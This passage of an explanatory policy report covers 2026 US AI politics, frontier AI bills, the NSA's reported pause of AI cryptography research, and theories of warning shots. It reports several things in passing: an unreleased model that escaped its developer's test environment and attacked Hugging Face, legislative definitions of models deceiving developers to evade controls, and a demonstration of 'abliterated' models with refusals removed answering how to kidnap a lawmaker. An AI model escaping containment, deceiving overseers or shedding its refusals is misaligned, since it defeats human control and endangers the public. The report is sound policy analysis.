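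Hawley's views on AI are consistent with a distrust of the companies. He objected when Trump tried to override state AI laws, and he wants to limit China's access to American technology. In October 2025, he and Blumenthal proposed barring companies from offering AI companions to children. An official who shares the hands-off camp's trust in private innovation would probably reject most of these positions.

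### What Bannon and Sanders each fear

In *Senator Bernie Sanders and Trump ally Steve Bannon unite*, Hale (2026) reported on 16 September that both men were calling for more oversight of AI. Sanders is a democratic socialist, and he and Bannon agree on little else.

Sanders and Bannon both fear that AI will eliminate jobs. In May 2025 Bannon warned that it would wipe out the entry-level office jobs that people in their twenties depend on. That October, Sanders's committee staff estimated that AI and automation could replace nearly 100 million American jobs within ten years. The estimate deserves little weight, because the staff produced it by having ChatGPT assess occupations.

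Sanders and Bannon also both fear concentrated power, but they blame different people. Sanders objects to a few billionaires owning the machines and keeping the gains. Bannon sees a technology elite that has captured his own party's government and is willing to help the Chinese Communist Party. On the risk of extinction, Bannon signed an open letter in October 2025 calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public supports it, and Sanders has now written a ban into a bill.

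Two people can support a ban for almost unrelated reasons. One may believe that superintelligence would kill everyone, while the other believes that it would work perfectly and leave only its owners with any bargaining power. If a company proved that its model always obeyed instructions, that should reassure the first person but would confirm the second one's fear. A tax that shared the profits among displaced workers might satisfy the second person but would do nothing to reassure the first.

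The alliance is probably strongest when it opposes legislation. Sanders and Bannon can both fight a law that protects AI companies from state regulation, but they would find it harder to agree on who should run a licensing office. In May, Bannon and his allies asked Trump to make testing mandatory, which would give more power to a president whom Sanders opposes on almost everything. Most of the testing bills also contain little about jobs, so even if they make models safer, those models may still replace the workers populists want to protect.

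### The split on the right

Republicans had their clearest fight over AI in 2025, when the hands-off camp sought a moratorium on state AI laws. When Senate Republicans tied the moratorium to broadband money that June, Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* had a subheading pitting "MTG" (Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene, then a Georgia Republican) against "Skynet" (the rebellious computer network in the *Terminator* films). On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

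Three groups on the right had an interest in that vote. Technology investors wanted one national rule or none. Populists such as Bannon saw the moratorium as a favour to companies they distrust. Family groups wanted states to be able to protect children from chatbots and sexual deepfakes, and the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group, campaigned against the moratorium for that reason.

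Family groups can hold this position without believing that AI could go rogue. A chatbot that encourages a teenager to self-harm is already dangerous, and parents can understand that harm without technical knowledge. This makes the groups useful allies for people who fear superintelligence, but it also means the White House could win them over separately. Its March framework included both child-safety rules and an override of state laws. If Congress passed the child-safety rules in exchange for the override, family groups might be satisfied, and people worried about loss of control would lose an ally and perhaps the state laws on frontier models too.

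Some Republicans are looking for a position between the investors and the populists. Representative Nathaniel Moran of Texas argued in December that the party should answer voters' worries with safeguards that still let America move fast. Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, co-sponsors the strongest of the current House proposals. She says companies should "show they've done their homework" before a powerful system goes into wide use, and she likes that the bill leaves room for Utah's own safeguards (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026)). She makes a conservative case for regulation that relies on states' rights and doesn't require hostility to technology.

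### Three bills for frontier models

By early December, members of Congress had put forward three serious bills on frontier AI. The oldest began as a nearly 300-page draft, the Great American AI Act, from Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican. The draft would have blocked state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Charlie Bullock of LawAI thought it was the best federal framework yet proposed, but that as written it would damage state law so much that it would do more harm than good (*Congress Should Do Something*, 2026).

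On 23 July three Republicans and three Democrats, including Obernolte and Trahan, introduced its core as the FRONTIER Act. That had taken seven weeks. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, called this fast for Congress on any issue. This version of the bill would still have overridden new state laws on outside audits, incident reports and risk disclosures for frontier models, according to Policy Gradients, a newsletter that supported it. In November Trahan revised the bill to let states set stricter requirements than federal law. Obernolte has not joined the new version, though Trahan says they are still talking.

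Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act in the Senate on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. The day before, Beyer, Maloy and Sara Jacobs, another California Democrat, published the text of their SAFE AI Act, which Targeted News Service lists as a discussion draft. An unrelated Senate bill from July, with the same short name, would prohibit federal agencies from using certain AI models (AIP, *Safeguarding Against Fabricated Exploitation Through Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act of 2026*, 2026). The table draws mainly on a comparison in *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

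| | FRONTIER Act, revised | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Trahan (Democrat) | Schiff (Democrat) | Beyer and Jacobs (Democrats), Maloy (Republican) |
| Regulator | A new one in the Commerce Department | A new one in the Commerce Department | A new one in the Commerce Department, with powers for CAISI |
| Who tests models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
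| Approval before release | Not required, but the government can block a dangerous model | Required | Models must meet federal standards, and the commerce secretary can block release |
| Liability | Not a central feature | Not a central feature | Developers answer for unintended actions their models take against third parties |
| Stronger state laws | Remain in force | Remain in force | Remain in force |
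| Status on 4 December | Revised text published in November | Introduced | Discussion draft |

All three bills will expire unless they pass before this Congress ends at the start of January, so their sponsors are in effect preparing for the next Congress.

FRONTIER and MONITOR rely on private testers. In the July version of FRONTIER, an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license and supervise them. The Washington Examiner opinion article *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* argues for this approach on the grounds that reliable tests do not exist yet. Licensing would turn a few small groups, which now depend on whatever access they can negotiate, into an industry able to attract money and talent. Testers who compete for developers' business may be too lenient, as credit-rating agencies were with mortgage securities before 2008. A regulator can reduce that risk by assigning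 testers to developers or withdrawing licences.

SAFE avoids the conflict of interest by using government staff, but CAISI has little money and no permanent head, and the White House has already interfered in its work. Evaluators who work inside the companies would at least see models that they use internally and never sell. That matters for loss of control, since the July model that attacked Hugging Face had not been released.

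Trump's June order covers only models that are very good at hacking, while the bills go well beyond that. The July version of Rep. Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act defines a reportable "critical safety incident" to include loss of control, according to her office's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). The definition also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if the deception happens outside a planned test and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Trahan's November revision adds a category of catastrophic risk called recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors with little human help.

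SAFE would go further and let CAISI limit how fast a company's models gain in ability, or how much the company puts into developing them. CAISI could also require a set level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. The draft's liability rule would help a company in Hugging Face's position claim damages from the developer whose model attacked it. The rule is close to what David Sacks says he prefers to licensing, though he would presumably dislike the rest of the bill.

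SAFE's biggest weakness is its timetable. Almost as soon as the bill became law, the commerce secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model, but most of the other measures would not start for 18 months. A new regulator does need some time to hire people and write standards. But the bill's boldest section is based on the concern that self-improving AI could arrive within a year or two, and anyone who shares that concern should want that section to start first.

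### What moved individual members

Several politicians have cited a particular event or warning as the reason for their views on AI, though politicians choose which reasons to give in public. Mike Rogers, the Republican nominee for the Senate in Michigan and a Trump ally, said in September that Dario Amodei's call to slow the industry had convinced him that "we must slow down development" until the government could catch up. Trump dismissed the same warning within days. Rogers's statement is more credible because it gained him nothing with Trump, but he was running in a swing state where worry about AI might win votes.

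The July escape gave the sponsors of FRONTIER a timely argument. One of them said in a release from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan that "just this week" an advanced system had broken out of its developer's test environment, and that such incidents should not "stay behind closed doors". Obernolte and Trahan had published their draft in early June, so the escape can't have been the reason for the bill, but it may have helped them recruit colleagues and finish quickly.

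Schiff says that people in California's AI industry have been telling him about an existential threat for years. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026), he described developers losing control of "rogue collusive AI agents" as "science fiction come to life". Incidents seem to have made him more insistent about a danger he already accepted. He also made an argument that doesn't depend on tests of AI models, comparing AI with social media, where he thinks Congress failed by letting companies regulate themselves.

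A bill from the Office of Rep. Whitesides would have CAISI track how far AI systems can carry out AI research by themselves. The office says the bill responds to a July statement in which more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the government to support an international effort to develop ways to pace automated AI development. The bill would require only monitoring, so members could support it even if they thought the employees were wrong.

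Evidence from AI labs may also have influenced Trahan's revision. In the week she published it, *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) described a sharp rise in fears of imminent catastrophe after a report suggested that AI had dramatically accelerated Anthropic's development work. Her new text addresses exactly that danger, but the timing alone doesn't prove a connection.

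### What voters want

Ordinary Republicans and Democrats differ less about AI than their leaders do. In a Pew Research Center survey of 5,023 adults in June 2025, before Mythos and the summer's escapes, 50 percent of Republicans and 51 percent of Democrats said the growing use of AI made them more concerned than excited.

Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll that month said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice of candidate. They conclude that voters "appear to have handed lawmakers a mandate" on AI. It is hard to say what the mandate is for, because the poll asked about AI and data centres together. A voter angry about a data centre's effect on electricity bills gave the same answer as one afraid of extinction, and none of the three frontier bills is about electricity.

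A poll that Transformer published in December found that voters want the next president to support an AI slowdown. Whether to slow AI down is closer to the question that divides Congress, but respondents give up nothing by agreeing. Support might fall if the poll mentioned lost growth or a Chinese lead, the two objections that Trump raises most often.

### What the midterms changed

Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House, against 173 for Republicans, and 56 of the 100 seats in the Senate. From January they will run every committee and decide which bills come to a vote. Hakeem Jeffries of New York is set to replace Johnson as Speaker, so Johnson's doubts will no longer keep AI bills off the floor.

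Investigations will probably come first, since committees can hold hearings and issue subpoenas without the president's signature. Incoming chairs have promised inquiries into AI companies, data centres and the industry's ties to the White House. Senator Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, joked on election night that Democrats would need "to plant new forests for all of the subpoenas". Democrats could subpoena material the administration has kept from the public, such as CAISI's unpublished evaluations and the August framework for reviewing models.

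Democrats have not yet settled who will lead on AI. In October Jeffries declined to rule out a select committee on AI, but some incoming committee leaders have lobbied against one to protect their jurisdictions. On 1 December Senate Democrats re-elected Chuck Schumer as leader over Chris Van Hollen of Maryland, who had backed a joint committee of both houses. Schumer has not said where he stands. Like the officials in the executive branch, these members may agree that AI is dangerous and still fight over who should deal with it.

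The parties agree most on keeping technology from China. In November, members of both pushed for stricter chip controls in the annual defence bill, after reports that US intelligence considered a woman close to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, to be a Chinese asset. Licensing records released by a Republican committee chairman showed that Commerce had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by May, though none had shipped by then. Hawks, populists and many Democrats can all support chip controls, which don't commit them to restricting American developers.

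### What a veto would mean

A bill on American models needs either Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto. An override takes two-thirds of those voting in each house, which is 290 in the House and 67 in the Senate if everyone votes. Democrats would need about 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators to join them. Most bills also need 60 supporters to reach a vote in the Senate, so Democrats would first need four Republicans there.

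FRONTIER probably has the best chance of being signed. It requires no licence and sets no binding federal safety standards, and its reliance on outside testers resembles what the administration is already doing. Hashim and colleagues reported that in early December Trump's Super Intelligence Force gave frontier developers until the end of the month to hire external safety auditors. But Trahan has removed the override of state laws, the part of the bill that the White House most wanted. Obernolte and his Republican co-sponsor Scott Franklin had promoted uniform national standards as one of the bill's benefits when they introduced the July version, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). If Trahan restores the override to win Republicans, she may lose Democrats who want their states to keep stricter laws.

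MONITOR would require AI models to be approved before release. Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect formalise the administration's current approach. Even so, Trump has reason to dislike the bill, because his officials can now delay a model or allow its release without following a published standard, and a statute would take away much of that freedom. The bill also has no Republican sponsor, so Congress looks unlikely to override a veto.

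Trump would be most likely to veto SAFE, because it would let officials slow the technology down, which he has refused to do. Overriding his veto would take the votes of about 31 House Republicans, and Maloy already supports the bill. The sponsors could improve their chances by offering the emergency powers separately, since Guthrie already supports a kill switch and Trump, who trusts his own judgement, may not mind having one.

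Democrats could also attach a provision to a bill that Trump needs. The annual defence bill is the usual choice, and Congress overrode his veto of one in January 2021. This works best for short provisions, such as a duty to report incidents or a larger budget for CAISI. Basu thought in September that meaningful agreement was unlikely before early 2029, whoever won the midterms. The election has made smaller measures more likely than he suggested, but Congress still lacks the votes to pass a licensing law over Trump's objection.

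States can regulate AI without waiting for Congress. The election raised the number of Democratic governors from 24 to 30 and gave the party full control of six more state governments. In November, California proposed emergency shutdowns and independent monitors inside the laboratories. Because the leading companies are based there, and none of the three federal bills would override a stronger state law, California may write the rules for frontier models before Congress does.

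## Why did the NSA step in over AI research on encryption?

When members of Congress published their frontier AI bills in early December 2026, the NSA had reportedly been privately restraining one kind of AI research for about two months. Three leading companies had told the government that their models were making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. Anonymous sources say the agency then asked the companies to pause that work, but the NSA disputes this.

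### What encryption protects

Encryption scrambles information so that only someone with the right key, in effect a very long secret number, can read it. It protects bank logins, private calls and Wi-Fi networks. Paoletto's *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* also lists cars and city electrical grids.

A customer and a bank's website have to agree on a key while strangers may be listening. Public-key encryption lets them do this by using mathematical problems that are easy in one direction and very hard in reverse. A computer can multiply two large prime numbers almost instantly, but finding the two primes from the answer could take longer than anyone can wait. Nobody has proved that these problems must be hard. Cryptographers trust them because experts have looked for shortcuts for decades without finding one that makes them easy. Pimpale (2026) warned in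 September, in *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It*, that AI might find one.

A shortcut of this kind would be harder to fix than the software flaws Mythos found. A browser maker can fix a flaw with an update, but a weakness in the mathematics affects every product that uses the method, so engineers have to replace the method itself, which can take years. Replacing it also doesn't protect messages that someone has already copied. In *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, Tsai (2026) quotes the NSA's warning that adversaries "are already collecting encrypted information to decrypt once the capabilities become available."

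If China learned of a weakness in encryption first, it could read American messages. If it learned that the Americans had found one, it could change its own encryption to keep the NSA from reading its messages.

Governments were already preparing to replace much of today's encryption because quantum computers could solve some of the mathematical problems it relies on far faster than ordinary computers. Nobody has yet built one powerful enough to do this. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the part of the Commerce Department that sets civilian encryption standards, has approved "post-quantum" methods based on different mathematics. Trump signed an order in June to speed up the change. Operators of national security systems faced a deadline on 1 January 2027 (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*).

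### What the companies found

Anthropic has published some of its results, and news reports have often confused them with the findings that alarmed the government. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described better attacks on a proposed method for digital signatures and on a simplified version of a common cipher. Neither attack affected systems in use. On 30 November the company published a theoretical attack on the mathematics behind two of the new post-quantum standards. Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT cryptographer and winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, says the attack would need a quantum computer with "astronomical" resources to threaten today's systems. Goldwasser's *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026) also points out that the research did not improve any known attack by an ordinary computer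 on the main methods of this type.

The findings behind the government's warning are still secret. In a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) said that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in "some of the cryptography that protects the internet" while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and "have always existed", but they do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. The companies said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not name the methods. In *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, Faisal (2026) writes that two people familiar with the findings told the Financial Times that the findings did not compromise RSA-2048, a standard that protects many websites and banks.

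It is hard to tell how serious the weaknesses are. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, notes that nobody has said whether the findings break a method completely or only make it weaker than cryptographers had assumed. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that the companies have not cracked encryption but believe they plausibly could with enough computing power. That report is consistent with the companies' claim that there is no "immediate threat", but it is much more worrying.

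The assurance about the new standards is also less independent than it looks. NIST (2026) said it had assessed the results "reported by Anthropic", probably meaning the published papers, and remained confident in its standards. The public is relying on the two companies' word about the secret findings. British cybersecurity officials confirmed that there was an undisclosed discovery and no immediate threat, but they may have relied on the same briefings.

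### From private briefings to a public warning

In private conversations that VandeHei dates to the summer, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI about their progress. The administration then asked the labs to pause work in this area. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China could steal the research.

Anthropic has been in a "holding pattern" since October, and Google nearly stopped its cryptography research in November, according to Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters report. In mid-November, OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, told staff to stop using the company's models on mathematical problems that could break encryption. He warned that a breakthrough could "melt the internet", according to Faisal, citing The Information. The New York Times reported that the NSA wanted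 any further work limited to a small team that coordinated closely with the agency. The NSA had also spent months using AI to test encryption standards itself.

On 2 December the NSA told the owners of national security systems to speed up the move to post-quantum methods immediately, and said the companies' discoveries and quantum computing together posed "a significant threat". *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the agency also issued guidance for operators to find and remove several methods that the government had not approved. VandeHei writes that the warning came sooner than even the companies had expected. Eight large technology companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, endorsed the warning.

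The same day, the NSA issued a calmer statement with the White House cyber office and the civilian cybersecurity agency, saying that recent AI advances did not present "an immediate and widespread threat" to the encryption concerned. Both messages can be right, because engineers may need to start a years-long repair at once even if nobody's bank account is in danger today. But the agencies didn't explain this or say what was wrong.

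Many people assumed that AI had cracked modern encryption. Rumours were already going round that it was close to solving P versus NP, a famous open problem with large implications for encryption. Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, wrote that he had been briefed on "a big deal" and could not give all the details. Bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, fell below $52,000. *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) reported that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, though they too wanted businesses to adopt the new methods quickly.

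The government and the companies coordinated better on Saturday 5 December. OpenAI and Anthropic issued their joint statement, promising to move their systems to post-quantum encryption by mid-2027 instead of several years later. They said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks. The White House circulated the statement alongside one from Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence and head of Trump's AI task force. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) quotes Clayton as saying that frontier companies must "act responsibly", as they had committed to do in September's White House accord. The accord had no penalties, but Clayton was now using it to remind the companies what he expected. An unnamed official addressed the public's fears more bluntly: "Bank accounts are not being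 drained. People don't need to hoard food."

### What the NSA denies

On 8 December, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026) reported that the agency disputed accounts that it had asked AI companies to pause this research. Its denial conflicts with anonymous accounts on several points, and the companies' public statements do little to resolve the differences.

| Question | Anonymous accounts | Public statements |
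|---|---|---|
| Did the government ask for a pause? | The New York Times and Reuters say the NSA did; VandeHei attributes the request to the administration | The NSA disputes the reports; OpenAI and Anthropic's joint statement does not mention a request |
| Did the companies stop? | Geo News: all three paused; VandeHei: unclear whether all did | OpenAI and Anthropic announced limits on access but no pause |
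| Is the NSA slowing AI? | VandeHei: it occasionally slows unreleased models | The NSA says it is not |

The conflict may be partly over wording. The NSA could have asked for a pause in code-breaking research and still deny slowing AI, because such a pause need not slow AI as a whole. A flat denial that it made any such request would be harder to reconcile with the reports of one from three news organisations, although they may have spoken to some of the same people.

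Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, came close to supporting their account in public. On a 6 December podcast, he called code-breaking research a "huge national security issue" and said the government had rightly decided that it gets to determine how such work proceeds and "who sees what when". He did not confirm a pause, but his remarks imply that officials had done more than listen to briefings. The evidence suggests that officials made some kind of request, but it is much less clear whether the companies felt free to refuse it.

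### An unpublicised regulator

VandeHei claims more broadly that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and occasionally slows them. He compares this to "a secret regulatory regime" and writes that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models", without naming them. Some may be publicly known cases, such as Anthropic's Fable or OpenAI's GPT-5.6, which the government held up in June. If other cases never became public, the government has been controlling releases more than its published policy suggests.

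Trump's June order on testing gives the NSA no power to reject a model. A rejection would therefore work only if the company agreed to it or feared some other power, such as export controls. VandeHei says it is not entirely clear why the administration keeps this screening quiet. He also thinks the NSA's role almost certainly helped Clayton get the task force job.

Trump called AI takeover a hoax in September, but he can let the NSA work on the threat of AI code-breaking without contradicting himself because it is a different danger. In their 2 December statement, the agencies echo his language, praising American leadership and "extraordinary prosperity" before discussing the weaknesses. Holding back finished models is harder to reconcile with his stated wish to leave AI alone. If VandeHei is right, companies already face some of the control that the hands-off camp opposes, and Trump has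 not had to defend it.

VandeHei calls the NSA's involvement "smart, proactive thinking" and argues that no other federal agency has the skill and staff for the job. He is probably right about code-breaking, particularly given CAISI's small budget. That is a reason to let the NSA do the tests, but it does not explain why the rules for a rejection should be secret too.

### Does a pause buy time or waste it?

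The first argument for a pause is that research results could be stolen. An attack on encryption is mostly knowledge, so a spy could copy it without stealing the model that found it. The laboratories are largely responsible for their own security, and each new result is one more thing they have to protect. A delay also gives banks, utilities and government agencies time to change their encryption before anyone can exploit a weakness. It somewhat reduces the danger from messages an adversary has already copied, too, because many secrets lose their value over time.

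Goldwasser partly agrees. She welcomes closer coordination between the laboratories, security agencies and cryptographers, and thinks researchers should disclose dangerous discoveries carefully to allow time for repairs. But she distinguishes careful disclosure from slowing the research itself. She argues that people trust encryption because it has survived decades of open attack, and that nobody can assume mathematics will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. Slowing legitimate research, in her view, does not stop an adversary from finding the same weakness. OpenAI and Anthropic cited her argument in their joint statement. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has an interest in the field's growth, though her argument does not depend on it.

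Her point about adversaries is strong if China is close behind. One of Reuters' sources said that the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months, and that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. On those figures, Anthropic has lost about two-thirds of that lead. The comparison is rough, because a Chinese lab with equally good models would still have to work on the same problems, and the NSA's own research has presumably continued.

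The value of more research also depends on what it examines. Engineers already know they need to replace the older methods, and they would do much the same whether an attack was two years away or five. Finding a better attack on those methods would therefore help defenders less than it would help a thief. Research on the new standards matters more, because a serious flaw in them would mean that governments and companies were spending years moving to something unsafe. The NSA would do the most harm by stopping research on the new standards. It could address much of the worry about theft by limiting who works on attacks against the older methods and how they store the results.

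The NSA may be planning tighter controls. Reuters' sources said the proposed rules it had shared with the companies would require security clearances for sensitive cryptography work, limit what commercial users could do and give the agency a "first look" at significant findings. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements. A clearance rule would particularly affect foreign researchers, some of whom could lose the right to read their own work.

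In the 1990s the government tried to control the use and export of strong encryption programs and failed. It might do better for a while this time, because only a few companies have models capable of these discoveries. Christopher Soghoian, an independent cybersecurity expert, told Reuters that "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math," and he expects the effort to fail because foreign companies will do the research.

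### Who checks the NSA?

The NSA's code-breakers may want to use a newly discovered weakness before anyone repairs it. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Soghoian (2026) asks whether the agency already knew about weaknesses that the companies now say have always existed. Only people with access to classified information can answer. The government has a process for deciding whether to disclose a flaw or keep it for spying, but Soghoian thinks the process favours secrecy. If the NSA had the right to see companies' findings first, it would face this choice more often.

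In this case the NSA did warn the public, and earlier than the companies expected, which counts against the suspicion that it meant to keep the discoveries for itself. But it did not say which methods were weak. Soghoian understands that the experts who know have promised to keep quiet and risk losing access to further information if they speak. NIST, which is responsible for the civilian standards, put out one short statement. Soghoian wants the government to brief independent cryptographers, let them talk, and use NIST instead of the NSA as its spokesperson.

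Naming a method too early might tell attackers where to look. Secrecy is also risky, because frightened companies may rush a change they would otherwise plan and test, and break important systems. Officials could reduce both risks by letting a few outside cryptographers examine the findings under confidentiality and publish a judgement of how urgent the danger is. The public would then have an assessment from someone other than the companies that found the weaknesses and the agency that may want to use them.

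### Why the camps did not fight over it

Accounts of the encryption episode don't mention quarrels between agencies like those over Mythos. One likely reason is that the NSA's expertise in codes gave it a much clearer claim to lead. Two possible rivals, Wiles and Cairncross, had also left before the warning came out.

The danger also fit what most of the camps already believed. Security hawks could see a secret that China might steal, and David Sacks had argued for months that the country should strengthen its computer systems. The NSA's mathematicians could check the findings themselves, so officials did not have to accept that AI might escape human control, or even trust the companies' motives. The first remedy was ready because NIST had approved the new standards and Trump had ordered a faster transition to them in June.

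The companies also had reasons to cooperate. Their own systems rely on the same encryption, and they lose less by pausing one line of research than by delaying a product they could sell.

Secrecy probably explains some of the calm, because the public did not learn of the reported request until 3 December and neither Sacks's allies nor the populists had much chance to object before then. By 7 December, Geller (2026) had reported in *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions* that large companies and independent experts believed research controls would hurt national security. That dispute is between the government and the industry, but it could also divide officials. If the NSA wants binding rules, somebody will have to decide which agency enforces them, and the Commerce Department has historically controlled the spread of American encryption technology.

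## When does a capability demonstration change minds in government?

Officials reacted differently to two alarms in the second half of 2026. The NSA acted on the companies' warnings about encryption, but Trump called AI takeover a hoax less than two months after OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had escaped and attacked Hugging Face. Each alarm was a capability demonstration, meaning an event, test or release that shows officials an AI system can do something they had doubted or not considered. Political scientists have asked since the 1980s why some alarming events change policy and most do not.

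### Policy windows and focusing events

John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*, first published in 1984, describes three processes that mostly run separately. Problems compete for officials' attention. Specialists work out proposals, often years before anyone wants them. Elections, interest groups and the public mood change what is politically possible. Occasionally all three line up for a short time, which Kingdon called a policy window. Someone still has to use the window, usually a "policy entrepreneur" who has put time and money into a cause and can present a favoured proposal as the answer to the new problem. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) add that most windows close before anyone can use them, because attention may move elsewhere.

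Spring 2026 fits this account well. Mythos supplied the problem, CAISI's voluntary tests supplied a model for the proposal, and David Sacks's departure made the politics easier. But almost any successful policy fits once people know it succeeded. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, in *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, acknowledge complaints that researchers apply Kingdon's ideas loosely and define his terms differently. To test the theory, researchers would have to identify the ready proposal and the favourable politics before seeing the outcome.

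Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997), a study of earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, developed Kingdon's idea of a "focusing event". Birkland defined this as a sudden, fairly rare event that harms a particular place or group, or reveals that such harm is possible. Officials and the public learn of it at almost the same time. He called these events "potential" focusing events because nobody can tell beforehand how much attention one will draw. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) gives two contrasting examples. The Exxon Valdez oil spill ended a long deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. School shootings also draw intense attention but seldom change policy, partly because rival groups promote their own accounts of the problem.

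Some AI demonstrations don't meet Birkland's definition of a focusing event, because officials heard about them well before the public did. Anthropic briefed officials on Mythos before announcing it, and the companies told the NSA about their encryption results months before the public warning. Officials who learn of a danger privately can act before opponents organise, but they do so without the public pressure that follows an oil spill.

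### What researchers expect from a "warning shot"

Writers on AI risk use "warning shot" for an event that reveals a much larger danger while there is still time to respond. *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, lists what such an event needs to work. It has to happen early enough, make a strong impression, and surprise people who had doubted the danger. Those people also have to blame AI for the event and turn against further AI development, and someone has to have a suitable policy ready.

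The essay predicts that many likely disasters would not change minds in government. Investigators might never establish that AI had helped someone cause a pandemic, since they still have not settled where COVID-19 came from. They could more easily trace a cyberattack on a power grid to AI, but governments would probably respond by using more AI for defence.

Whether a capability demonstration succeeds depends partly on the response people hoped for. Officials responded to Mythos mainly with defensive measures. Someone who wants to halt frontier development would presumably count this as a failed warning, while an official who wanted safer banks would call it a success.

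The Hugging Face attack followed several incidents that drew much less reaction. *What Makes a Warning Shot?*, a newsletter essay from August 2026, lists some of them. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that Chinese state hackers had used its coding tool to automate 80 to 90 percent of the work in several operations. Congress held a hearing that also covered quantum and cloud computing. That winter an attacker used Claude and ChatGPT to break into nine Mexican government agencies and steal hundreds of millions of records. On 1 July the security firm Sysdig described what appeared to be the first ransomware attack run by AI from start to finish, and few people outside the specialist press noticed.

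By contrast, policymakers responded to the Hugging Face attack within days of OpenAI's disclosure. On 3 August the leaders of a House cybersecurity subcommittee called in OpenAI's chief executive for a briefing, and 15 Republican state attorneys general told the company to preserve its records.

*What Makes a Warning Shot?* suggests that officials noticed partly because the laboratories stressed that the incident mattered. The details of the Mexican case, by contrast, were published by little-known security firms. Officials may also have been responding to an accumulation of incidents. DeLeo and colleagues report that single events tend not to open policy windows and that repeated experience of a problem does more. *Warning shots*, an essay that treats inattention as the main obstacle, argues that smaller incidents and deliberate publicity could eventually be enough. These explanations are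 hard to tell apart here because the best-publicised incident also came after the others.

### Do demonstrations persuade legislators?

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda, asks how researchers could stage controlled scenarios that serve as convincing warnings. There is little experimental evidence on this. In the closest large experiment, *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting* (2023), Schiff and Schiff worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 state legislative offices. Some emails told a story about AI, some gave expert information, and the control emails described only the organisation. The researchers measured clicks on further material and participation in a webinar. Expert information raised engagement by 28 percent over the control and stories raised it by 34 percent, and the study concludes that the two worked about equally well.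 But clicks show only interest, and a legislator who reads the material may still vote against every AI bill.

*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports surveys of 524 local elected officials in spring 2022 and 504 in spring 2023, before and after the release of ChatGPT. The share who thought the government should regulate AI rose from 56 to 74 percent overall, from 43 to 68 percent among Republicans, and from 75 to 84 percent among Democrats. ChatGPT, which anyone could try, may have persuaded more officials that AI should be regulated. The surveys can't prove this, because other AI systems and a great deal of news coverage appeared in the same year. The officials served counties, towns and cities, and had little influence over frontier models.

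In April 2026, House members tried "abliterated" models, whose ability to refuse requests has been removed. Researchers from NCITE, a counterterrorism centre at the University of Nebraska at Omaha funded by the Department of Homeland Security, showed them the models in a closed session. Andrew Garbarino, chairman of the House Homeland Security Committee, asked a model how to kidnap a member of Congress and got an answer in under three seconds. The committee's *House Lawmakers Get a Chilling Demo of 'Jailbroken' AI* (2026) reprints Politico's account of the session.

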